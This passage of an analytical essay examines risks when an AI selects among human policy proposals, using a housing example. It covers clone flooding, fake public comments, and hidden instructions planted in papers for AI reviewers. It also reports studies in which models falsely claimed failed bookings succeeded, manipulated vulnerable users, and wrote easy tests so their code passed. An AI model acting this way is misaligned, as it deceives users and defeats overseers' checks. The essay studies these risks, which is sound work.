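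Some rules for combining rankings are better than others at ensuring a stable menu, meaning one where no proposer can gain by entering or withdrawing. If one plan would beat every other in a head-to-head majority vote, and the rule always picks such a plan, any menu that includes it is stable. Lang and colleagues show that even when there is no such plan, the Copeland rule, which picks the plan that wins the most head-to-head votes, always has at least one stable menu if the number of voters is odd. Under plurality voting, there may be no stable menu even with four plans.

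A quantilizer is vulnerable in a different way, because the number of plans in its top fraction depends on the length of the menu. If a menu of 100 loses ten weak plans, a quantilizer that draws from the top tenth chooses among nine plans instead of ten. The tenth-best plan is no longer eligible, and the chance of each of the others rises from 10% to about 11%. Adding weak plans has the opposite effect, which is one reason a proposer might submit many of them.

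### Choosing partly at random

Withholding a plan can also hurt the city directly. Suppose a developer has two plans. The basin plan is worth 10 to the developer and 3 to the city, and the hillside plan is worth 5 to the developer and 8 to the city. If the city approves any plan that benefits it, the developer will submit only the basin plan, as with the mergers in Armstrong and Vickers's example.

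In *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, Guo and Shmaya (2022) work out which approval rule minimizes the city's largest possible regret when the city doesn't know which plans exist or how likely they are. Regret is the difference between what the city gets and what it would have got from the best available plan. If the developer can submit only one plan, the city always approves a plan that is good enough for it. It approves a weaker plan with a probability that falls as the developer's own gain from the plan rises.

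If the city always approved the hillside plan but approved the basin plan only 40% of the time, the developer would expect 4 from the basin and 5 from the hillside, and would submit the hillside plan. This works only if the city is willing to turn down the basin plan even when it is the only plan that exists and would do some good. If the city always had to choose something from the menu, the developer would have complete control.

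The city can do better by letting the developer submit both plans. Suppose it would approve the basin plan 60% of the time if that plan were submitted alone. The developer would then expect 6 from submitting it, more than the 5 from the hillside plan, and the city would expect only 1.8. If the developer submits both, the city can pick the basin plan 20% of the time and the hillside plan 80% of the time. The developer still expects 6, so it has no reason to hide the hillside plan, and the city now expects 7. Guo and Shmaya show that two plans per proposer are enough to get the full benefit. One is the plan that would give the proposer the highest expected gain if submitted alone, allowing for the chance of refusal, and the other is the plan that is best for the principal.

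This randomness solves a different problem from a quantilizer's. Guo and Shmaya assume that the principal can see what each submitted plan is worth. Their two-tier rule always approves the best plans and randomizes over weaker ones to stop proposers from hiding better plans. A quantilizer randomizes among the plans that look best, because those may be the ones with hidden drawbacks. If the AI overrated the basin plan enough, the two-tier rule would put it in the top tier and always approve it.

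A quantilizer also gives proposers somewhat less reason to chase a high score than a selector that always picks the top-scoring plan. If it draws at random from the top ten, a plan gains nothing by moving from fifth place to first, but moving from eleventh to tenth raises its chance of being chosen from zero to one in ten. Proposers would therefore still compete to reach the top ten, and the score needed to get there would rise as they all improved. Only a draw from the whole menu would remove the incentive, and then the city would get no benefit from the AI's judgment.

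A city worried about both problems could draw at random from the top plans and sometimes keep the fallback when the plan it drew was mediocre. Officials would have to stick to that decision rather than give in and approve the plan.

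## Flooding the menu with copies and hidden instructions

A proposer who can't raise a plan's score can still raise its chances by submitting it many times. A clone is a near-copy of another proposal on the same menu, and changing a few words is enough to make one. Exact copies make no difference to a maximizer that gives each plan a fixed score, because every copy of a losing plan gets the same losing score. But a quantilizer picks at random by weight, and if every item on the menu has equal weight, each clone adds to the plan's share of the total weight.

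In the housing example, a random draw from the top tenth has an average hidden cost of 100 when the flood-basin plan scores highest. Suppose a group that wants to build on the basin adds 20 clones of that plan, so that 21 of the 120 plans are harmful. If the clones score as well as the original, harmful plans fill all 12 places in the top tenth, and the average hidden cost rises to 1,000.

Taylor's theorem still holds, but the expected harm under the base distribution is now 175 units. The theorem limits the AI's expected harm to ten times that, or 1,750 units, which is useless because no plan on the menu can do more than 1,000. Ten clones would have been enough to make the harmful choice certain.

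| Clones added | Harmful plans on the menu | Chance of adopting one | Base cost | Limit with q = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 of 100 | 10% | 10 | 100 |
| 5 | 6 of 105 | 57% | 57 | 571 |
| 10 | 11 of 110 | 100% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 21 of 120 | 100% | 175 | 1,750 |

On a menu of N plans, a group with the top-scoring plan needs (qN − 1)/(1 − q) clones to fill the whole draw. That is 80 clones with 100 plans and a q of 0.45, and 110 clones with 1,000 plans and a q of 0.1. A less selective AI and a longer menu both increase the number of clones needed, but the extra clones take little more effort if a computer writes them.

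The trick takes many more clones when the plan scores lower. If the flood-basin plan ranked 20th, adding 20 clones would not get it into the draw, because the 19 better plans would fill all 12 places. With 200 clones, the draw would grow to 30 places, and the harmful plan and its clones would take 11.

Reworded clones can also move a plan up the ranking if the AI's score depends partly on wording, and a maximizer is vulnerable to this too. If the scores for different wordings follow a bell curve, the best of 21 will on average score about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean.

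### Independence of clones

In elections, similar candidates often hurt each other instead. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) describes Oregon's 1934 election for governor, in which two Republicans split a clear majority of the vote and the Democrat won. In 1987, T. N. Tideman, who remembered winning a school election after nominating his opponent's best friend, proposed a standard for voting rules that avoid such effects. Candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. A rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether one of the clones wins, or whether any other candidate wins.

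Berker and colleagues give an example with 12 voters. Here A1 and A2 can stand for two versions of the same housing plan.

| Voters | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | A1 | A2 | B | C |
| 2 | A2 | A1 | B | C |
| 4 | B | C | A2 | A1 |
| 3 | C | A2 | A1 | B |

If the plan with the most first choices wins, B wins with four. Without A2 on the ballot, A1 would win with five. The single transferable vote avoids this by repeatedly eliminating the plan with the fewest first choices and passing each of its ballots to that voter's next choice. It picks A1 whether or not A2 is on the ballot. According to *Cloning in Elections* (2014), Schulze's rule and a revised version of Tideman's own "ranked pairs" rule are also independent of clones.

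Independence of clones doesn't ensure the better version wins. Nine of the 12 voters prefer A2 to A1, yet the single transferable vote picks A1. This could matter a great deal if one version put the homes uphill and the other in the basin. A stricter standard, composition consistency, requires a rule to pick the best version of the best plan. Berker and colleagues found that most of the clone-independent rules they examined fail this standard, but they also found a way to modify almost any reasonable voting rule so that it passes.

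Tideman's standard needs adapting for a quantilizer, which gives each plan a chance of being chosen instead of naming a winner. Under a natural version, copying a plan shouldn't change the combined chance of all its versions or the chance of any other plan. A quantilizer with equal weights fails this test, since 20 clones raise the combined chance of the harmful plans from 10% to 100%.

The definition of a clone also doesn't identify copies reliably when an AI does all the ranking. With only one ranking, any ten neighbouring plans count as clones, however different they are, because the AI has ranked no other plan between them. To find the copies, the city would have to collect rankings from many residents or judge similarity from the plans themselves.

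### Grouping similar proposals

The city could group similar proposals and give each group the weight of one plan. The 21 harmful plans would then share a weight of 1 in 100, which would bring the base cost back to 10 and the limit back to 100. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) develops weights of this kind for items whose distances from one another are known. The weights have to change smoothly, so a slight rewording can't suddenly give a clone the weight of an independent proposal.

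For housing plans, someone would have to define the distance between any two plans. The text of a bill for 100 homes around the basin may differ by one digit from that of a bill for 600, though only the larger development floods. People can also use a language model to reword 20 clones so that they look like unrelated plans. Grouping also discards evidence of agreement. If 21 residents independently suggest building over an old rail yard, the city counts their suggestions as one.

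Shared weights also give opponents a way to hurt a good plan. Suppose they submit nine worse versions of one of the top ten plans, and all ten versions share its weight. If the worse versions score too low to enter the draw, the good plan's chance falls from 10% to 1%. The city could prevent this by giving the group's whole weight to its highest-scoring version. But the AI would then maximize within each group, and a proposer could submit many wordings, hoping that one would get an inflated score.

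### Limiting submissions and counting supporters

A limit of one plan per proposer doesn't make the draw independent of clones, but it makes clones harder to add. The group would need ten allies to fill the top tenth. If the city allowed two plans per proposer to get the benefit that Guo and Shmaya describe, five allies would be enough. A strict limit would also keep an agency with 20 good ideas from submitting more than one.

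Weighting plans by their number of supporters works better in principle. If 1,000 of a city's 100,000 residents back the flood-basin plan and each resident has one vote, which they can split among plans, its versions have a combined weight of 1%, however many there are. But residents must not be able to cast a full vote for more than one plan. If the 1,000 supporters could do so for all 21 versions while everyone else backed one plan, those versions would get 17.5% of the weight, and the base cost would be 175 again.

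This remedy also depends on the supporters being real. If each supporter has one vote, about 10,000 false supporters would raise the plan's weight from 1% to 10%, enough to fill the whole draw if the plan had the top score. Public consultations have received far more than 10,000 suspect messages.

### Gas heaters in Southern California

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted 7 to 5 against rules to encourage a switch from gas heaters to electric ones. The agency, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, had estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Before the vote it received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, while most items get fewer than ten comments.

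The comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that the public affairs consultant Matt Klink took credit for using the platform. Klink, who is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility, didn't answer questions about who paid.

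It is unclear whether AI wrote any of the comments. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denied using AI in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools for personalizing messages. Clevinger had earlier attributed the volume of comments to outreach to more than half a million people.

It is also unknown how many of the named senders had agreed to take part. The agency contacted 172 people, and only five replied. Two confirmed their comments, and three knew nothing about the ones sent in their names. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of unauthorized comments could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Staff found other reasons for suspicion. Several messages under different names came from a single CiviClick address, and one thanked the agency's executive officer for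 opposing a rule the agency itself had written.

Agency insiders told the *Times* that the comments almost certainly influenced the vote. But the board was under other pressure. Manufacturers and utilities had lobbied against the rules, and a federal prosecutor threatened to sue if the board passed them, LAist reported. Klink counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents, and many speakers at the meeting worried about the cost. The result would have been reversed if two members had changed sides, but we can't tell from the vote count what persuaded any of them.

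Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that 22 elected officials called for an investigation into this case and a similar one in the San Francisco Bay Area. Green's *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (2026) reports that, in the Bay Area case, a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters against a rule on gas water heaters. The agency's staff later recommended a one-year delay. As in Los Angeles, the timing doesn't prove that the letters caused the decision.

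These campaigns added apparent support for one side rather than extra policies to a menu, so they are more relevant to weighting policies by number of supporters than to clones. They also targeted human officials, who could discount a suspicious pile of emails. An AI that calculated weights from the number of supporters would count every fake unless someone had built in a check.

### Net neutrality in 2017

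The fakes in an earlier American case are much better documented. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was considering repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking, slowing or charging extra for particular services. It received more than 22 million comments. Arbel (2021) reported that New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that a campaign funded by the broadband industry had submitted millions of the fakes in favour of repeal. If the FCC had weighted the options by number of comments, real commenters would have supplied less than a fifth of the weight.

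One person could submit nearly as many comments as an industry. A single college student apparently submitted about 7.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. Law & Crime reported that about 8.5 million of the fake comments used the names and details of real people without their consent. Checking that each supporter existed would not have exposed those comments.

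Schneier on Security (2021) argues that investigators caught this scheme because it was relatively crude, and that AI can now produce large numbers of comments that seem genuine. Software that groups near-identical messages would therefore miss many of the fakes in a more careful campaign.

### The cost of checking

A city could count only supporters who confirm their support, but this would exclude many real people. In Los Angeles, 97% of those the agency contacted didn't reply. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the agency is considering human verification for every comment. One planner interviewed in the article prefers light checks, such as asking for a ZIP code, because demands for personal data put people off. A campaign that already has people's names and addresses would easily pass such a check.

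California passed a law on the problem in September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) excludes AI systems from the "persons" who may take part in various public proceedings, and bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person took part. People may still use AI for help, as long as the volume and frequency are reasonably consistent with ordinary human participation. If Clevinger is right that the Los Angeles campaign didn't use AI, the ban on AI impersonation would not have covered it, even if the senders were fake. Ten people each submitting a clone of the same housing plan would also be within the volume limit.

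Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). They argued that officials had no clear way to identify AI-written comments and might have to question members of the public about them. One of the groups pointed out that Californians can legally comment at local meetings under an alias. A city that weights plans by verified supporters would have to limit that anonymity, or pay an independent body to check identities and keep them from officials.

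### Hidden instructions to the AI

A proposal can also contain text meant to influence the AI that scores it. In July 2025, Lin's *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* reported that 18 academic papers contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* describes a separate count of 17 papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. It is unclear how much these instructions affected any reviews.

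If such an instruction worked on a governing AI, it could give the flood-basin plan the top score whatever the plan contained, and a maximizer would then adopt it. On a menu of 100 plans, a quantilizer with a q of 0.1 would still have only a 10% chance of choosing that plan, but this protection would disappear if the proposer put the same instruction in ten clones.

The city could have clerks rewrite every plan in a standard form before the AI read it. This would probably remove most hidden instructions and make clones easier to spot. But the AI would then be judging the clerks' versions, and a clerk who left out the sentence about floodwater could do as much damage as a dishonest proposer.

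## How the selecting AI could influence what gets proposed

A governing AI that only chooses among human proposals can still influence what people propose. People who want their plans chosen will study its past decisions and write their proposals to match. The proposals could gradually come to reflect the AI's judgment instead of human judgment, whether or not anyone intended this.

### What the AI chooses and why

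Facebook's news feed shows how a selector that writes nothing can affect what political parties produce. In 2018 the company changed its ranking formula to favour posts that made people interact. Its internal points system counted a like as one point and a significant comment as 30. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported from internal documents that one Polish party estimated the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Some European parties told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

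Independent data only partly support the parties' account. A Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021) described an analysis by Dominik Batorski, who runs a social media analytics firm. After 2018, negative posts by Polish parties were more likely to be shared widely. But one major party had already turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections, and the main page of another became more positive after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, and the party in Facebook's report is unnamed. There is therefore stronger evidence that the formula changed which posts spread widely than that it changed what parties wrote.

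If the AI explains its choices, proposers no longer have to guess what it will accept. Courts already influence legislation by explaining their rulings. *The Charter Dialogue between Courts and Legislatures* (Hogg and Bushell, 1997) examined 65 cases in which Canadian courts struck down a law for violating the country's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Courts frequently suggested how to fix the law, and legislatures often followed the suggestion. In 44 of the cases the legislature amended the law, usually with fairly minor changes. The paper defends this as a democratic dialogue because the legislature makes the final decision. That defence doesn't apply to a governing AI, because the AI makes the final decision. If it rejects a housing plan for leaving cheap land by the river unused, it has largely determined the next plan, which may put houses in the flood basin.

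### Forecasts and repeated rejection

Forecasts can change what seems feasible. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Similarly, if a city's AI predicted that nobody would finance a housing plan, lenders might stay away and its sponsor might drop it.

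*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested how people respond to being predicted. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first always held $1. The second held $3 if a system had predicted that they would take it alone, and was empty otherwise. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. In one study, 15% of people gave up that dollar by taking only the second box when a random device had filled it, but 42% to 45% did when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, although the AI had predicted nothing. In another study, the AI made the same prediction in all five rounds, and its accuracy still rose from 51% to 59% because people changed their choices.

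Human experts had a somewhat larger effect than AI in hypothetical scenarios, so the problem isn't unique to AI. A councillor deciding whether to spend a year on a bill also has more reason to question a forecast than someone playing for a few dollars.

An AI can also outlast the people whose proposals it rejects. Politicians retire and campaign groups run out of money, but an AI can apply the same standard for decades while the fallback stays in force. Suppose it rejects every rent-control plan, and a quarter of the remaining supporters give up each year. After five years, fewer than a quarter of the original supporters would be left. Eventually the menu would contain no rent-control plans, and it would be hard to tell whether the AI had discouraged people from proposing them or the public had lost interest.

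### A stable menu can be a bad one

Perdomo and colleagues developed a mathematical framework, performative prediction, for models that change the data they are used on. Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result from using it. Here, D(θ) would be the menu that people submit when the AI chooses according to θ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss on a data point z, the model's performative risk is:

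PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θ)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest average loss when each model is measured on the data it would produce. A performatively stable model has the lowest average loss of any model on the data that the stable model produced, so retraining it on those data changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the loss function meets certain conditions and the model's effect on the data is weak enough.

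*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves with a short example that this stable model can be the worst one possible. In a housing version of the example, an AI gives a share θ of the building budget to large public schemes. Agencies prepare these schemes more carefully when they expect more money, so the benefit per unit of budget is z = 0.8θ. Building a lot at once also causes disruption, which reduces the total benefit by θ²/2, so the city's net benefit is θz − θ²/2. Each year the AI sets θ to the share that would have been best for the previous year's schemes, which equals that year's z.

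| Year | Share of budget | Quality of schemes | Net benefit | Best share for those schemes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Cutting the share to 0.80 after the first year would raise the benefit from 0.30 to 0.32 if the schemes stayed as good, but the agencies then put in less work, and the benefit falls to 0.19. The process ends with no budget and no worthwhile schemes. This outcome is stable because funding bad schemes would waste money. If the budget had never been cut, the city could have had a benefit of 0.30 every year. An auditor who compared each decision with the schemes the AI had seen would find nothing wrong.

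*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a more hopeful result. Suppose a plan's measured success is αf + βh, where f is the plan's quality, h is the AI's prediction, and β is the strength of the feedback, for example from investors who back plans with high scores. If engineers add a large enough penalty δ on big predictions, repeated retraining leads to a prediction of αf / (1 + δ − β). When β is the same for every plan, each prediction is the plan's quality multiplied by the same number, so the AI ranks the plans correctly.

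The ranking can go wrong if some plans benefit more than others from a high score. With α and δ both at 1, a plan of quality 1.0 that gets no feedback ends up with a score of 0.5, while a plan of quality 0.8 with feedback (β) of 1 ends up with 0.8 and wins. Quality in this model also includes only what the city measures, so it wouldn't include hidden costs.

### Influence the AI seeks

The AI could have these effects on proposals without intending to. It could also have a motive to influence them if its objective counted how well its later decisions turn out. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition of an aligned AI adds up welfare over all future states, so an AI that met it would have a reason to prefer policies that lead to better proposals later. That might be useful, but an AI with slightly wrong values would steer future proposals towards policies it wrongly favours.

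Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when machine learning systems learn to change their own inputs. A system may have an incentive to do this without learning to act on it, and changing the training method can then bring out the behaviour. In one test, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowered its immediate reward by half a point and raised its reward in the next round by one point. An agent trained only on immediate reward should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did.

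That often changed when the researchers trained many agents at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The reward was the same, but agents that had helped their future selves did well and were copied. A city that tried several AIs and kept the one with the best record would be selecting in a similar way. An AI that had discouraged proposals it found hard to judge would look better on its record, and the city might keep it for that reason.

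*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) found that a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed simulated users towards the same preferences. One that considered only the next click had a weaker version of the same effect.

Later experiments found similar behaviour in language models. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model to win approval from simulated users. The model learned to respond to failures of its booking tool by claiming that the booking had worked or by talking users out of the trip. A governing AI might similarly discourage people from proposing policies it would otherwise have to deal with. In another task, the model learned to manipulate the 2% of users who were vulnerable while treating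 the rest normally, so a check of typical conversations could easily have missed the problem.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a model write tests for a program and then write the program to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests that its programs passed without properly solving the task. This is fairly close to a governing AI arranging an easier set of proposals to choose from, because the first step determines what the second has to deal with.

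The researchers designed these tasks to reward manipulation, and the models are now old. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) notes that most evaluations of newer models use a fixed set of prompts, although users change how they write as they get to know a model. None of these experiments had a model choose among policies for many rounds while people wrote each new menu. A city would need a test like that before relying on its AI.

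### Judging each decision separately

MONA, the 2025 paper's training method, rewards each step separately, so the model gets no credit for writing tests that make its later program look good. In the programming task, the MONA-trained model scored lower on its own tests than the ordinarily trained model but did better on the real task. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards.

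A governing AI could similarly judge each plan as if later menus were fixed. It would still have to consider long-term effects, such as a flood 20 years from now. MONA accounts for such effects by adding an overseer's estimate of an action's future value, made without seeing what the action leads to. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on the results of letting a second, unchanging model finish a task, the manipulation returned. Having to ignore results is a serious drawback for a city, because results are often the only way to discover a plan's hidden harms. The method also can't stop an AI from manipulating the overseer, and it may prevent the AI from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

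A short horizon can even make unintended influence worse. The AI in the budget example considers only the schemes already proposed, so it cuts the budget until nothing is left. An AI that anticipated the agencies' response would keep paying for large schemes. The city could keep the short horizon and have elected officials commit to a minimum budget, so that people rather than the AI decide which kinds of proposals to encourage.

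### Rotating selectors and comparing cities

Krueger and colleagues also tried moving agents between copies of an environment, so that if an agent changed its copy, the next agent there would get any benefit. This greatly reduced the unwanted behaviour in their simple tests but didn't work well in a simulated news recommender. Three cities could similarly swap their AIs every year. This would be less useful if all three AIs were copies of one model with the same long-term goal, since each would gain by influencing which proposals the next one receives. Rotating different AIs would also make it harder for proposers to learn what any one of them rewards.

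To find out whether its AI is changing what people propose, a city needs to know what they would have proposed without the AI. Hardt shows that three successive versions of a model are enough to calculate the strength of the feedback, but only if nothing else changes. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the theory to cases where both the model and outside events change the data.

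A comparison with similar cities that have no AI selector would help separate the two. Suppose the share of plans that build on flood-prone land rises from 4% to 12% in cities with an AI and from 4% to 7% in the others. The AI would then account for about five of the eight points. The true effect could be larger if developers submit the same plans everywhere. Carroll and colleagues approximated having no recommender by using one that picks at random, and a city could do the same by choosing plans by lot in a few randomly selected districts. Such comparisons can detect influence whether or not the AI seeks it, but only after it has happened and only in what someone measures.

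### Giving no reasons

An AI that gives no reasons would have much less opportunity to steer proposers, since a page of reasons can convey more than years of weekly choices. But proposers would still learn from its choices, and residents would have no explanation to challenge in court. The city would also lose a good way to find errors in the score. For example, if the AI explained its choice of the flood-basin plan in terms of homes, cost, rents and travel times, a hydrologist could notice that the explanation left out flooding.

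The city could keep most of this benefit by publishing the AI's marks for each plan on a fixed list of criteria and having officials write any further explanation. The marks would show what the AI had left out, and they would give it far less room to send proposers a message than a page of its own prose would. A developer could still see which mark to raise next year, so the city would be accepting some AI influence on what gets proposed in exchange for a better chance of catching the AI's mistakes.

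## Proposals written by AI under human names

A governing AI that only chooses among proposals can influence them indirectly, but text written by the AI tools people use for drafting can enter the list directly. If a councillor asks a chatbot for a housing plan and submits the answer as her own, it still looks like a human proposal. The restriction was meant to keep out policies that no person would think of, and it does this less well if people submit text they haven't thought through.

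### How often lawmakers use AI to draft

The best figures come from Sweden and Britain. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, examined 13,565 motions by members of the Swedish parliament and 4,209 written statements to the British one. They took 1,400 texts from each country written before chatbots were widely available, had an AI summarize each one, and then had an AI write a new text from the summary alone. They used these pairs to train a program to distinguish human from AI writing. The program adds up a weight for every word and pair of neighbouring words, so anyone can check why it flagged a text.

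| | Sweden, 2021–22 | Sweden, 2025–26 | Britain, 2021 | Britain, January to April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged as a whole | 0.03% | 6.5% | 0.13% | 2.1% |
| At least one paragraph flagged | 1.0% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 15.5% |

Hardly anyone in parliament could have used a chatbot in the earlier periods, so those figures are essentially error rates. If the error rates stayed the same, at least 8.5% of the recent Swedish motions and 13% of the British statements contained some AI writing. The error rates may have risen, though, because people who read a lot of AI text can pick up its phrases.

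The Swedish figures matter more here because motions are proposals, while British written statements mostly announce what the government is doing. But the Swedish sample leaves out motions shorter than 2,000 characters, which were more than half of the total. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* reports no significant differences between parties. The researchers also searched the texts for the names of popular chatbots and related words, and found no text that disclosed the use of AI.

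For *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the US Congressional Record and every bill introduced since January 2023 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram classified about 3% of floor speeches and 26% of "extensions of remarks" (written additions to the record, such as tributes and congratulations) as largely AI-written. Decker relied on Pangram's reputation for avoiding false alarms and did not report an error rate for speeches from before ChatGPT.

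Decker also had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, rate how liberal or conservative each text was. In both parties, AI-written text was more socially progressive than the member's ideology would predict, by about 30% of the gap between the parties. The effect was smaller in bills, where it seemed to come from resolutions rather than substantive legislation. Decker suspects the effect reflects the writing style of AI companies' models and members' choices about which texts to write with AI. Claude may also have rated texts as more progressive because of their AI phrasing. There is therefore stronger evidence that AI changes how members of Congress sound than that it changes which policies they propose.

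A detector run on finished bills could miss much of the AI drafting, because lawyers in the House of Representatives often rework bills before members introduce them. In August 2026 The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* summarized a Politico investigation into those lawyers' workload. One person who had advised the office said its lawyers spend longer fixing AI drafts than they would writing the bills themselves. Some drafts confuse a tax credit with a deduction or a grant. Others cite the wrong statute, or define "state" in a way that excludes Washington, DC, from a federal programme.

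Nobody has published a count of these drafts. Requests to the office were only 5.7% higher in the first 13 months of the current Congress than in the same period of the previous one, so any strain from AI probably comes more from the time each draft takes than from the number of drafts. But AI use may well grow. At a US House of Representatives hearing in December 2025, a speaker said that 150 members' offices had licences for Microsoft's Copilot and that every office could get them from January.

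### Porto Alegre's water meters

In June 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT to write a law to stop the water department from charging property owners to replace stolen water meters. He submitted the answer unchanged, and the council passed the law unanimously without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. It took effect on 23 November, according to Scottish Legal News' *Brazil*, and Rosário then revealed its origin. Fox News quotes him as saying that if he had revealed this earlier, the proposal "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote".

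A document from the city council, the Câmara de Vereadores de Porto Alegre, shows ChatGPT's text next to the version by the council's drafting staff. Rosário's prompt asked only for a ban on the charge. ChatGPT added a 30-day deadline for replacing a stolen meter, and a rule that customers wouldn't pay for unmetered water if the department missed the deadline. ChatGPT's text also let the department charge owners whose negligence had made the theft possible, which weakened the ban Rosário requested.

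The drafting staff corrected the language, fitted the text into a 1987 law and removed an article that let the department write further rules. They kept all three additions, so AI had still chosen much of the policy.

The additions look reasonable, and who pays for a water meter matters little. In a long housing bill, the same process could determine where the homes go and who pays if they flood. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, which is very weak by current standards. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would also write a longer and more convincing bill, and a busy sponsor might check it less.

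### Does an AI prefer AI writing?

If a governing AI's score favours AI-style writing, sponsors who draft with AI will have an advantage even when their policies are no better. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI-AI Bias*, tested for this preference using descriptions of products, scientific papers and films. They paired a human description of each item with one by an AI model, and asked five models to choose between them. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time.

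These choices could reflect a taste that models share or a special preference for their own writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to separate the two. The five models that chose were also the five that wrote, so Żatuchin could fit this equation to the share of times each model's text won:

share = μ + a + b + γ

Here μ is the average, a is how highly all the models rate the writer's text, and b is how highly the choosing model rates AI text in general. The last term, γ, applies only when a model judges its own text, so it measures any extra preference for that text.

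Across all three datasets, γ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. When Żatuchin tried all 120 ways of matching writers with choosers, 17 gave a γ at least as large. An extra preference of five points would probably have shown up in the data, but one of three points could have been missed. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and says readers should bear this in mind, but the calculations use the original study's public data.

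A study of hiring seems to contradict this. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 resumes from before the spread of generative AI and had several models write their own versions. When judging the resumes, the models strongly preferred their own versions to the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. The measured bias ranged from 67% to 82% across the major models. In simulated hiring, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written resumes.

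Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that much of the self-preference in earlier studies is an artifact. A model that gets a hard question wrong may also be unable to judge other answers to it, so it sometimes votes for its own answer by guessing. To test this, they replaced the model's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and asked the first model to judge again. It often voted for the replacement nearly as readily as for its own. Judges' uncertainty accounted for on average 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

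These studies conflict less than they seem to, because they compare different texts:

| Study | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laurito and colleagues | Any model's text against a person's | Strong preference for the model's text |
| Żatuchin | A model's liking for its own text against its liking for other models' text | No detectable difference |
| Xu and colleagues | A model's own text against a person's | Strong preference for its own |
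| Xu and colleagues | A model's own text against another model's | Varies by model |
| Roytburg and colleagues | A model's own wrong answer against another model's wrong answer | Most of the apparent self-preference disappears |

Xu and colleagues compared a model's resumes with human ones, but a general preference for AI writing could have produced the same result as a preference for the model's own writing. Their comparisons between models test self-preference better, and the results were mixed. DeepSeek-V3 clearly favoured its own resumes, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no consistent preference. Roytburg and colleagues replaced one AI answer with another, which removes the effect of any preference that models share. Their correction therefore doesn't undermine the finding that models prefer AI writing to human writing.

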